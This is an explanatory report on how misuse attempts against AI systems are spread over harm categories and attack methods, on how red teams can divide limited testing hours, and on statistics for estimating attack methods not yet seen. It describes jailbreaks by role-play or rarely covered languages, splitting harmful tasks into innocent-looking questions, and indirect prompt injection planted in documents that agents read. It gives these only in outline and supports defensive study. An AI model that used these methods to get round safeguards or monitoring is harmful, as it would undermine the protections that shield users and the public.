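# How misuse attempts against AI systems are distributed, and how to divide red-teaming effort

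## Misuse attempts, attack methods and red teams

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system for a harmful purpose that its provider forbids. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Some users want help with fraud, malicious software, sexual abuse material or weapons. Providers build safeguards against such requests and also use red teams to test their systems. A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before attackers do. The practice draws on methods from computer security.

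Misuse attempts are more common for some purposes and methods than for others, and no red team has time to test every combination. The distribution of attempts and the way the team divides its time therefore both matter.

### How providers protect a deployed model

After its first round of training, a language model tends to continue whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then have human raters or other AI models judge its answers, and train it towards the answers that rate highly, including refusals of harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, describes this refusal training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. This is partly because developers need concrete examples of failure before they can train against them. They collect successful attacks and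 teach the model to refuse them, and attackers then look for new ones.

Filters add a second layer of defense. An input filter is a separate program that reads each request and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. An output filter does the same with the answer before the user sees it. The provider blocks the exchange if the estimate is above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more honest users. Such filters are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, although they can add considerable delay and computing cost.

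A provider can also monitor a user's conversations over time, notice patterns that aren't visible in any single message, and restrict or close the account. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described one such restriction. Its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. However, Bengio and colleagues note that enforcement can hinder useful safety research, and that some misuse is hard to detect, for instance when a person splits a harmful task into small, innocent-looking questions.

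Specialists call the combination of layers "defence in depth", because a misuser has to get past all of them. For the model layer alone, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the company chose the tests itself, and a real misuser can try again after a refusal.

All of this assumes that the provider runs the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone who downloads them can remove the refusal training and run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't filter requests or close the user's account. Providers' counts of misuse attempts therefore don't include this use.

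### What counts as a misuse attempt

A misuse attempt is a use of an AI system that aims at something its provider forbids because it is harmful. It counts as an attempt whether the model refuses the request or answers it in full.

The word "aims" makes the definition hard to apply. A student, a health official and a would-be attacker could all ask about the weak points of a country's defences against biological attack in the same words. Whoever counts attempts has to infer the aim from the conversation and will sometimes get it wrong.

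Published definitions also disagree on whether the misuser must get around something. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes "misuse enablement" as an attack in which someone deliberately circumvents the technical restrictions on a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), instead defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. If a count required circumvention, it would leave out a person who plainly asks for a scam letter and receives one, and it would record no misuse of a model without safeguards. NIST's wording works well for its purpose, which was to catalogue attacks, but a count of attempts needs the intent-based definition.

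The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under a stated rule for success. The rule matters because one evaluator may count any answer that is not a refusal, while another counts only answers that would have helped the attacker.

### Plain requests, jailbreaks and planted instructions

The simplest method is to ask directly. The model may refuse, or it may comply because its training did not cover the case or because the request looks like ordinary work. For example, a request for a polite letter about an overdue invoice looks like routine office writing even when the invoice is fictitious.

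A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its training or filters would otherwise block. The attacker might frame the request as part of a fictional role or write it in a language that the safety training covered poorly. NIST calls this a direct attack because the attacker is the system's main user and needs only the ability to send it messages.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, document or email, to make the agent act against its user. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, for example by browsing or running code. The attacker may never interact with the model directly. NIST explains that the attack is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Databases have had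 a similar flaw for decades, in which text a stranger typed into a form ran as part of a command.

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections call for different defences. Closing the account used in a jailbreak removes the attacker, but in an indirect prompt injection the account belongs to the victim. Refusal training also helps less against injections, because the planted instructions are often for actions, such as sending a file or making a payment, that the agent should perform when its user asks.

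### Harm categories and methods as a grid

A list such as "fraud, jailbreaks, malware" mixes harm categories with attack methods. Fraud and malware are what the misuser wants, and a jailbreak is a method of trying to get it. Two careful people could therefore file the same attempt at fraud by jailbreak under different headings.

The remedy is to give each attempt one label of each sort. The list of labels into which people sort attempts is a taxonomy, and NIST gives a reason for keeping methods separate in it: the techniques for getting around safeguards are often the same across different kinds of misuse. The two sets of labels then form a grid. Each combination of a harm category and a method is a cell, and a cell is something that an analyst can count and a red team can test. Suppose that a provider sorted 1,000 misuse attempts as follows:

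| | Plain request | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 620 | 130 | 50 | 800 |
| Malware | 110 | 60 | 20 | 190 |
| Weapons knowledge | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 737 | 193 | 70 | 1,000 |

One of the nine cells holds 62% of these hypothetical attempts, and the two largest cells together hold 75%. Concentration is the degree to which a few labels account for most of the attempts, and there are several ways to measure it. Jailbreaks make up 16% of the fraud attempts but 32% of the malware attempts, a difference that the row and column totals alone don't reveal.

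The zero could mean that the combination makes little sense, or that it is rare and 1,000 attempts were too few to include it. Planted text that makes a laboratory's research agent send out restricted files would belong in that cell. There may also be methods that have no column yet. The probability that the next attempt uses a method not yet seen in the sample is called the missing mass, and it can't be read from the nine cells.

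### What a red team does

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. It also reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria. In practice, a team picks a target, such as using a jailbreak to obtain malware, then writes attempts, judges the answers against a rule for success and reports what worked. The developer repairs the safeguard, and the team reruns the old attacks to check that the fix works.

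Shah and colleagues distinguish capability tests, which show whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, from red teaming, which shows whether the safeguards suffice. A red team's failure to break the safeguards is weak evidence that they suffice, since outside attackers may put in far more effort. The researchers therefore propose giving the red team unfair advantages, such as loosened filter thresholds or full knowledge of the safeguards.

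In-house staff are well suited to much of this work because they know the system and can test it before release. But they may share the blind spots of the people who built the safeguards, which is why Shah and colleagues want the two groups kept apart. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, found that red teaming often faces tighter operational constraints in industry than in universities, where it tends to be more systematic.

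Outside experts bring independence and rare knowledge to red-teaming. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs an external red team. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. UK AISI also reported that its biosecurity exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many different requests.

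Public competitions, which pay outsiders to attack AI systems, produce many attacks but cover models and behaviours unevenly. The security firm Gray Swan runs one on indirect prompt injection with government institutes and large developers, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of it between late 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) drew a test set of 2,679 successful attacks, covering 41 forbidden behaviours, from a competition of this kind. The researchers wanted up to nine attacks for each pairing of model and behaviour, but some pairings yielded fewer and some yielded none.

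Automated attackers are programs that usually combine three models. One writes attacks, the target answers, and a third judges the answer so that the first can improve its next attempt. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming works, of which 190 described automated approaches and 38 manual ones. Programs do not tire, but they lack the knowledge of a chemist or a fraud investigator, and their results depend on the judge. Feffer and colleagues concede that a different judge could have given them completely different success rates.

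### Why testing hours are scarce

Skilled attacks on well-defended models can take hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies (2025), who leads UK AISI's red team, put the effort at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Stronger safeguards increase the effort needed, and UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of the newest ChatGPT.

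Red-teaming budgets are small by comparison. The manual exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed gave people between 30 minutes and two weeks, and paid from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for an expert. Computing power limits automated attackers instead. PAIR, a well-known attack program, stops after 20 queries.

Coverage is the share of a stated set of harm categories and attack methods that a team has tested, with a stated amount of effort in each. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), existing red-teaming practice suggests that the main aim is to cover the whole range of possible harms. A taxonomy of 10 categories and 20 methods has 200 combinations. One tester could test a single model once on all of them in a working week at ten minutes each, but would need 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks, at five hours each. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures vulnerability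 at a particular moment, and new attacks or changes to the model can put it out of date.

### Where attempts fall and where testing should go

How misuse attempts are distributed over the grid is a separate question from how a team with limited hours should divide its effort over it. If a team gave each cell hours in proportion to its attempts, plain requests for fraud in the grid above would receive 62% of the time and jailbreaks for weapons knowledge 0.3%, which is about seven minutes of a 40-hour week.

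Severity is the expected harm from one successful misuse. Suppose that one attempt in ten succeeds in each cell, and that a successful plain request for fraud does one unit of harm, perhaps because it yields a clumsy letter that the fraudster could have written without help. The 620 plain requests for fraud would then cause 62 units of harm in expectation. If a successful jailbreak for weapons knowledge does 1,000 units of harm, the three attempts would cause 300 units in expectation, nearly five times as much harm from about 0.5% as many attempts.

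Severity does not determine how to divide the hours either. A tester may learn within minutes whether plain requests for fraud get through, and further hours would mostly confirm the result. Testing the weapons cell may take a whole day to produce any result. The severity figure is also the least certain. If it is 100 units instead of 1,000, the three jailbreaks cause 30 units of expected harm, and the common cell is again the worse of the two.

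## Counting misuse attempts and measuring how concentrated they are

The 1,000 misuse attempts in the grid above are hypothetical. The grid includes every attempt and labels each one correctly, which no real dataset does. Real counts come from data that people collected for their own purposes, such as enforcing a provider's rules, and each collection leaves out some misusers. Cui (2026) notes in *The Statistical Compass* that every dataset reflects earlier choices about what counts as one record, which records to include and what to divide by. These choices all affect how concentrated misuse appears to be.

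### Where the counts come from

| Source | Usual unit | Whom it includes | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat logs | Prompt or conversation | People who agreed to let researchers publish their chats | People who avoid services that publish their chats |
| Banned accounts | Account | Users whom the provider caught and chose to ban | Users whom the provider didn't notice |
| Providers' case reports | Operation, often with several accounts | Misusers whose cases the provider chose to publish | Routine misusers, and cases the provider keeps private |
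| Incident databases | Incident | People whose misuse did visible harm | People who failed, or whose use of AI nobody noticed |
| Forums | Post or shared prompt | People who publish their methods | People who keep their methods secret, or copy without posting |
| Competitions | Submitted attack | Contestants, often paid for success | Most people with a real harmful aim |

Public chat logs contain honest conversations as well as misuse, so an analyst can work out how common misuse is among the users whose chats were logged. The logs are usually too large to read, so analysts look for misuse with a classifier, a program that labels each conversation. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, and the classifier flags 90% of the misuse and 1% of everything else. In a million conversations, it flags 900 misuse attempts and 9,990 honest conversations, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations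 are misuse. If many of the false alarms come from security professionals, malware will look like a far more common purpose of misuse than it is.

Records of banned accounts should contain fewer false alarms if staff review each case before closing the account. But they include only accounts the provider noticed. A later section examines one such sample, the 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse.

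Case reports are even more selective. Providers have reason to write up operations that are new, large or instructive, so a case report is good evidence that somebody used a method but almost no evidence of how common the method is. Incident databases include only harms that somebody noticed, connected with AI and reported, so they miss AI-written scam letters that read like any other scam letter.

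Forum posts show methods more directly, but a method posted once may have been used thousands of times or never. Providers can also read the post and fix the weakness, so people with a valuable jailbreak have a reason not to share it.

In competitions, the organisers decide which harms the contestants attempt. The test set of indirect prompt injections described earlier had a quota for each pairing of model and behaviour, which partly determines how often each behaviour appears. Contestants also choose which weaknesses to look for. *STAR* (2024), a paper on guiding human red teamers, warns that people with an open-ended task may drift towards weaknesses they already know or can exploit easily. Rewards for harms that are easy to identify can strengthen this tendency.

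### Prompts, accounts and incidents

The choice of unit, such as accounts or prompts, can reverse a finding. Suppose 100 accounts misuse a chatbot. Ninety-five of them make plain requests and send four prompts each, while the other five run programs that send 1,000 jailbreak prompts each. The jailbreaking accounts are 5% of the total but send 93% of the prompts. The prompt count measures the load on the provider's filters, while the account count is closer to the number of people who chose each method, although one person can open several accounts.

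Conversations lie in between and are the better unit when a person splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, because no single prompt would count as misuse. Incidents can't be converted into any of the other units, because someone may use one account to defraud hundreds of people or dozens of accounts to commit a single fraud.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters against jailbreaks, describes a programme that invited outsiders to break the filters and received 113 reports of jailbreaks. The researchers also estimated how many hours participants worked by dividing time into equal blocks, counting the blocks in which participants were active and multiplying by the block length. They chose the block length whose estimates best matched the hours participants gave in a survey. The number of reports alone can't show how hard the filters were to break, because time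 spent on failed attempts adds to the hours but not to the reports.

### Detection bias

A provider catches some misuse methods far more often than others, which distorts any count based on caught attempts. Suppose 80% of misuse attempts use method A and 20% use method B, and the provider catches 10% of the A attempts and 1% of the B attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, it catches 80 that use A and 2 that use B. Method B therefore makes up about 2.4% of the caught attempts, roughly an eighth of its true share.

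If the provider knew both detection rates, it could divide each count by its rate to recover the true figures of 800 and 200. But the figure for B would rest on only two detected attempts. If the provider had happened to catch one, its estimate would have been 100, and if it had caught four, 400.

The rates are also hard to learn, because the provider doesn't know what it missed. Its staff could read a random sample of all conversations, including those that raised no alarm, but this is slow when misuse is rare. At one attempt per 1,000 conversations, they would have to read 100,000 conversations to find about 100 attempts, of which about 20 would use method B.

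Better detection can look like a change in attackers' behaviour. If the provider improves its detection of B from 1% to 5%, the share of B in the caught sample rises from 2% to 11%, even though attackers are doing what they did before. A report that a method is "growing" therefore means little unless detection stayed the same.

People disguise misuse attempts to avoid detection, so samples of caught attempts probably underrepresent disguised methods relative to plain ones.

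### Top shares and the effective number of methods

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of attempts with the k most common labels. Suppose five methods have shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The top one accounts for 50% of attempts and the top three for 85%. The measure is easy to explain, but it depends on the choice of k and ignores how the remaining attempts are spread.

A rank-frequency curve shows every label's share at once. To draw it, the analyst sorts the labels from most to least common and plots each one's share against its rank. A steep early drop means a few methods dominate, while a long, low tail means there are many rare ones.

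The effective number of methods summarises the curve in one figure, 1/Σp², where p is the share of each method. The sum Σp² is the probability that two attempts picked at random use the same method. With five equally common methods, that probability is 0.2 and the effective number is 5. With the shares above, the sum is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325 and the effective number is about 3.1, so the attempts are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over about three methods.

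Because of the squaring, rare methods hardly affect the result. That is reasonable for judging whether a few methods account for most attempts, but the result would be a poor guide to danger, since a very rare method may be the one that gives access to weapons knowledge.

Detection bias affects all of these measures. In the example with methods A and B, the true effective number of methods is 1.47, but the number calculated from caught attempts is 1.05, so the provider would conclude that it faces practically a single method.

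### How the taxonomy changes the answer

Suppose an analyst splits the most common of the five methods into five separate methods, each with 10% of attempts. The top three labels' share of attempts falls from 85% to 45%, and the effective number rises from 3.1 to 8, even though nobody has changed how they attack the system. Concentration therefore depends on both the attempts and the taxonomy, and a statement such as "three methods account for most misuse" has no clear meaning without the list of labels.

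The same applies to the choice between methods and cells. The hypothetical grid in the previous section has an effective number of about 1.7 across its three methods and about 2.4 across its nine cells.

Published taxonomies don't help much in deciding how many labels to use. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares three taxonomies that cover language-model errors rather than misuse but raise the same problem. One has 17 categories for at least about 10,000 observed failures, and another has 15 to 20 for about 300,000. A sample up to thirty times larger produced about the same number of labels, perhaps because people prefer lists of a manageable length. Because such totals don't show how the number of categories grew as the data accumulated, the paper proposes drawing many smaller samples from the same failures and plotting how many categories appear at each sample size. A curve that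 is still rising at the full sample would suggest that more categories remain to be found.

A sensible rule for a red team is to put two attacks under one label if the same repair would stop both. Names in research papers don't follow this rule, since a single attack may appear under many names. One attempt can also combine several methods, such as a fictional role and an unusual language. If the analyst counts it under both labels, the shares add up to more than 100% and the formula for the effective number no longer applies. To avoid this, the analyst has to choose a main method for each attempt or treat common combinations as labels of their own.

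### Why a straight line does not establish a power law

People often claim from a rank-frequency curve that a distribution follows a power law, meaning that the share of the method at rank r is proportional to 1/rᵃ, where a is a fixed number. On logarithmic axes, such a curve is a straight line with a slope of −a. This matters to red teams because a power law can have a heavy tail, in which the rare methods together account for a large part of all attempts.

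But many curves look straight on such a plot, particularly if it has few points. The analyst has sorted the labels, so the points always fall from left to right. Ten labels also cover only a factor of ten in rank, so a bend is hard to see.

The five shares above, which did not come from any law, illustrate the problem. A straight line on the log-log plot accounts for 96% of the variation in their logarithms, which looks like strong support for a power law. However, an exponential decline, in which each method is about 41% less common than the one before it, accounts for 97%. The two curves fit the five methods almost equally well, but if they continued indefinitely, the power law would put about half of all attempts beyond the fifth method, while the exponential would put about 7% there.

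To test properly for a power law, the analyst finds the one that makes the observed counts most probable, generates many artificial samples from it and checks whether the real sample fits worse than most of them. The analyst then fits other curves, such as the exponential or the log-normal, and compares how probable each curve makes the data. With a dozen labels, the comparison will often not show which curve fits best. In that case it is better to publish the shares and say that the shape of the tail is unresolved.

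### Estimating methods that nobody has seen yet

If no attempt in a random sample falls under a label, the analyst can still put an upper limit on how common that label is. For a sample of 1,000, the limit is about 0.3% of all attempts, at 95% confidence. A method that nobody has thought of has no label to check, so the analyst has to estimate the missing mass, which is the chance that the next attempt uses a method not seen in the sample.

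The standard tool is the Good-Turing estimator, f₁/n, where n is the number of attempts in the sample and f₁ is the number of methods that appear exactly once. Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025, *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*).

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 attempts, 12 methods appear exactly once. If an analyst removes each attempt in turn, checks whether its method appears among the others, and puts it back, 12 of the 1,000 will look new, because every other method has at least one more example in the sample. The next attempt therefore has an estimated 1.2% chance of using an unseen method, which means a new method should turn up about once in 83 attempts.

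The statistician Anne Chao proposed estimating the number of unseen methods, which the missing mass doesn't give, as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of methods that appear exactly twice. If f₂ is 6, the estimate is 144/12, or 12 unseen methods. Dividing the missing mass by 12 gives an average share of about 0.1% per unseen method.

Chao's figure is a minimum. It would be about right if all the rare methods were equally common, but some are probably much rarer than others, and few of the rarest appear among the methods seen once or twice. The same 1.2% of attempts could come from 12 unseen methods or from several hundred. A provider concerned with the volume of misuse may find 1.2% tolerable, but a red team that has to find every serious weakness still has at least a dozen methods to discover.

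The team can also use the estimates to decide whether to keep collecting attempts. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives a formula from ecology for the number of new types a larger sample would reveal. With the figures above, a further 1,000 attempts would reveal about 7.6 of the 12 missing methods. Ecologists normally advise against projecting beyond twice the original sample size.

### How far off the estimate can be

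Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate a guarantee for the Good-Turing estimator that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003. If the draws are independent, then with probability at least 1 − γ the true missing mass M satisfies

|M − f₁/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

The guarantee holds for any distribution of true shares. For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the right-hand side is about 0.16, a margin of 16 percentage points. With an estimate of 1.2%, the guarantee therefore rules out only values above about 17%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take a sample of roughly 257,000 attempts.

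Typical errors are much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for any distribution. At n = 1,000, this bound corresponds to an error of about 2.5 percentage points.

Chang and colleagues describe narrower intervals based on the sample's own counts. One extends 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n either side of the estimate, which gives a range of about 0.2% to 2.2% in the example. It performed well in their simulations with 100 to 1,000 equally common outcomes, but it is an approximation, and samples of misuse may not resemble the simulated ones. It also fails when every method in the sample appears at least three times, because f₁ and f₂ are then both zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. For such cases, Chang and colleagues give another interval, which would run from zero to about 0.4% for 1,000 attempts.

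A better formula would not help much here, because the Good-Turing estimate already has little bias (systematic error). With independent draws, its bias is at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 attempts. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) proposes an estimator with less bias, but labelling mistakes and attempts that aren't independent can cause far larger errors than the bias it removes.

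How attempts are labeled matters because both estimates depend on the rarest methods. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the two estimators to samples from language models, notes that counting paraphrases as separate entries inflates f₁ and so overstates how much is new. Suppose that 6 of the 12 methods seen once are rewordings of common ones. Correcting their labels halves the missing mass, to 0.6%, but cuts Chao's estimate from 12 methods to 3, because that estimate uses the square of f₁. An analyst using either figure should therefore check by hand every method seen once or twice, which here means reading only 24 attempts.

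### What software testing has shown

Software testers face a similar problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to another program to try to make it fail. If the fuzzer runs for a week without finding a flaw, the tester needs to know whether to stop. Böhme proposed treating fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, where each input is an animal and each kind of program behaviour is a species. The Good-Turing method then estimates the chance that the next input will trigger a behaviour not seen before.

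In one example, Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer on an image-processing library and counted the different paths that inputs took through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million, and by Chao's estimator, the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths within its reach. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the estimated coverage was about 98%. Running the fuzzer for six more days raised that estimate by less than two percentage points. A tester with these figures could reasonably have stopped after the first day.

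Chao's estimator is supposed to give a minimum, but in this example the counts at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths, and the estimate after a full week was only 5,408. The minimum holds on average and for independent draws, and a fuzzer's inputs aren't independent, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that found something new. This also makes its progress uneven. In a separate forecast, Böhme's formula predicted that the share of code the fuzzer had reached would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

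Even so, the estimators did reasonably well in a larger trial, in which Böhme tested six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The errors shrank as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer builds on its successes. However, the results apply only to what that fuzzer can generate. A red team's estimate is similarly limited to methods that the people or programs in the sample might use, and a different group of attackers could use different methods.

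### Copied attacks and changing attackers

Misuse attempts are probably less independent than a fuzzer's inputs. One person posts a jailbreak on a forum and hundreds of others paste it into a chatbot. Someone whose request fails sends it again with a word changed. A method that one person invented then appears many times in the sample, so f₁ no longer reflects how often people invent new methods.

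*Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an extreme case in which Good-Turing fails at any sample size. Outcomes come from a list far longer than the sample, and each one repeats at least twice in a row before the next begins. At most two outcomes, at the edges of the sample, can appear only once, so with 1,000 draws the estimated chance that the next draw is new is at most 0.2%. But if each outcome repeats two or three times with equal probability, the true chance is about 40%. More data makes the estimate worse, because it moves closer to zero while the true chance stays the same.

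Much milder copying would distort the estimate in the earlier example. If each of the 12 people behind the methods seen once had sent the same attempt twice, f₁ would be zero, and so would the estimated missing mass. An analyst could correct for this by counting groups of related attempts, for example by counting each method once per account or treating all near-identical texts as a single draw. The estimate then refers to the next account or the next original text, and the analyst has to report it that way.

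No group size is obviously correct. Software testing has the same problem, and researchers there have often grouped inputs into 15-minute intervals. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose repeating the calculation with other intervals, such as 60 minutes, and plan to do this for 12 estimators and 32 real programs. If the estimated totals disagree by more than their margins of error, the estimator is probably unreliable. A red team could similarly group attempts by account, then by day, and compare the estimated number of methods.

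The estimators also assume that every draw comes from the same distribution, but attackers change over time. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs of an automated attacker that learned from its results. By round 12, its prompts for any given forbidden behaviour were 37% to 39% less spread out in meaning than at the start, and it succeeded more often. The exact figures deserve some caution because part of the drop came from changes in prompt length and the stopping point depended on the data. But if the team sampled only the later rounds, it could find few rare methods because the attacker had narrowed its search, and wrongly conclude that little remained to be discovered.

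### Uses with language models

Estimating how many attack methods remain unseen does not appear to be an established practice in AI red teaming. Researchers have used the same tools on language models for other purposes. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), for example, estimates how much a model knows but has not yet expressed. It uses a smoothed version of Good-Turing that draws on items seen three or more times as well as those seen once or twice, which makes longer projections more stable.

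Statistical work on red teaming has looked at success rates. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, and treats new requests separately from repeated tries at the same one. The two can have very different chances of success. If the average success rate is 10% and every attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. But if one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, ten tries at a single randomly chosen request have only a 10% chance.

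In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a test that finds no harmful answers should reassure a developer. If the developer wants to know whether a model answers harmfully to 1% of prompts or 0.5%, a clean result on 458 roughly independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by ten. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, which is very weak evidence.

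Kaur's calculation treats the test prompts as a fair sample of what the model will face. If the testers wrote all of them using ten known methods, more prompts of the same kind would give a more precise failure rate for those ten but would not reveal whether an eleventh method works.

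## What misusers ask AI systems to do

No public dataset shows how misuse attempts divide among fraud, malware, sexual abuse material, weapons knowledge and other harm categories. Public chat logs come closest for ordinary users, although the tools that label them detect only some kinds of harm. Providers see far more misuse than any outside researcher, but they mostly publish a single total or a selection of unusual cases.

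### Flagged content in public chat logs

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers gave people free, anonymous access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in return for permission to publish the chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million, collected from April to August 2023 on a website where visitors could try 25 models and compare their answers.

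OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Sexual content was by far the most common reason in both.

| Label | Flagged LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | Share of all 54,427 flagged | Share of WildChat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% | 5.93% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% | 0.70% |
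| Violence | 9,499 | 17% | 0.79% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% | 0.14% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% | 0.05% |

One conversation can have several labels, so the percentages for LMSYS-Chat-1M add up to about 127%.

Zhao and colleagues also state that sexual content made up 88.51% of the flagged user turns in WildChat. That doesn't quite match the last column of the table, which comes from their appendix and implies about 98%. The ranking is the same either way. If every flagged turn had a single main label, 88.51% would put the effective number of harm categories at about 1.3 at most.

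Some flagged messages are repeats. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, re-analysed the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M turn by turn. A moderation tool had flagged 3.65% of user turns, about 71% of them for sexual content (2.58% of all user turns). The researchers also searched for hostile phrases with their own detector. Of the turns flagged by either tool, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier flagged turn, so counting flags overstates the number of different requests.

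The harassment label can cover requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes and stories, as well as abuse aimed at the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues examined 223 turns that the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate and their own detector had missed. Users abused the assistant in only 8.1% of these turns and requested toxic content in the rest.

The figures also depend heavily on who used each model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B included a flagged user message, compared with 3% for the smaller Vicuna-13B. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations with harassing content ranged from 0.54% to 7.21% across 24 models. Most of that variation was present in the first message, before the model had answered, which suggests that some models attracted different users or requests.

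Neither log is a fair sample of chatbot users in general. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their rates as typical of deployed systems, because many visitors to the website came to test models. Zhao and colleagues say WildChat's anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a service that requires an account. The same moderation tool flagged 3.08% of user turns in a small sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, about half the WildChat rate. Both logs are also more than two years old.

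### What the moderation labels leave out

None of the moderation tool's five labels covers fraud, malware or weapons knowledge. A polite request for a scam letter contains nothing sexual, hateful or violent, so the tool would probably not flag it. The 88.51% is a share of flagged turns, and converting it into a share of misuse attempts would require knowing how many attempts the tool had no label for.

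The sexual label also includes requests that may not be misuse, such as explicit fiction about adults, on which providers' rules differ. The published breakdowns group these requests with sexual material about children, which is far more serious.

Classifiers miss a lot of harmful content even in the categories they cover. Zhao and colleagues ran a second tool, Detoxify, on WildChat and found that at least one tool flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. They checked turns that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. Zheng and colleagues also found many potentially harmful conversations that the moderation tool had passed.

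A longer list of labels gives some idea of what the five leave out. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper on how models refuse requests, used a classifier with 14 categories, including indiscriminate weapons and non-violent crimes (which covers fraud and hacking). It describes the harmful prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M as heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. The researchers drew 60 prompts from this pool to reflect what people naturally ask, capping each category so that none would dominate. None of the 60 was about weapons or non-violent crime.

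Finding no such requests among 60 prompts is weak evidence that they were rare on the website in 2023. A category that made up 5% of prompts would be missing from a random sample of that size about one time in 20. The classifier may also have overlooked requests that resembled ordinary work.

### Accounts banned and child-safety reports

Providers' enforcement figures are more recent and much larger. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). This is more than sixteen times the 690,000 accounts it banned in the first half of 2025. For the second half of 2024, it reported 1.1 million bans (Anthropic, 2025).

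This doesn't mean that misuse rose sixteenfold. Anthropic bans accounts for harmful use, but also for breaking its commercial and consumer terms or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. The company doesn't split the 11.4 million by reason, so the share banned for harmful use is unknown. One operator can also open thousands of accounts, and better detection would raise the count even if misuse stayed the same.

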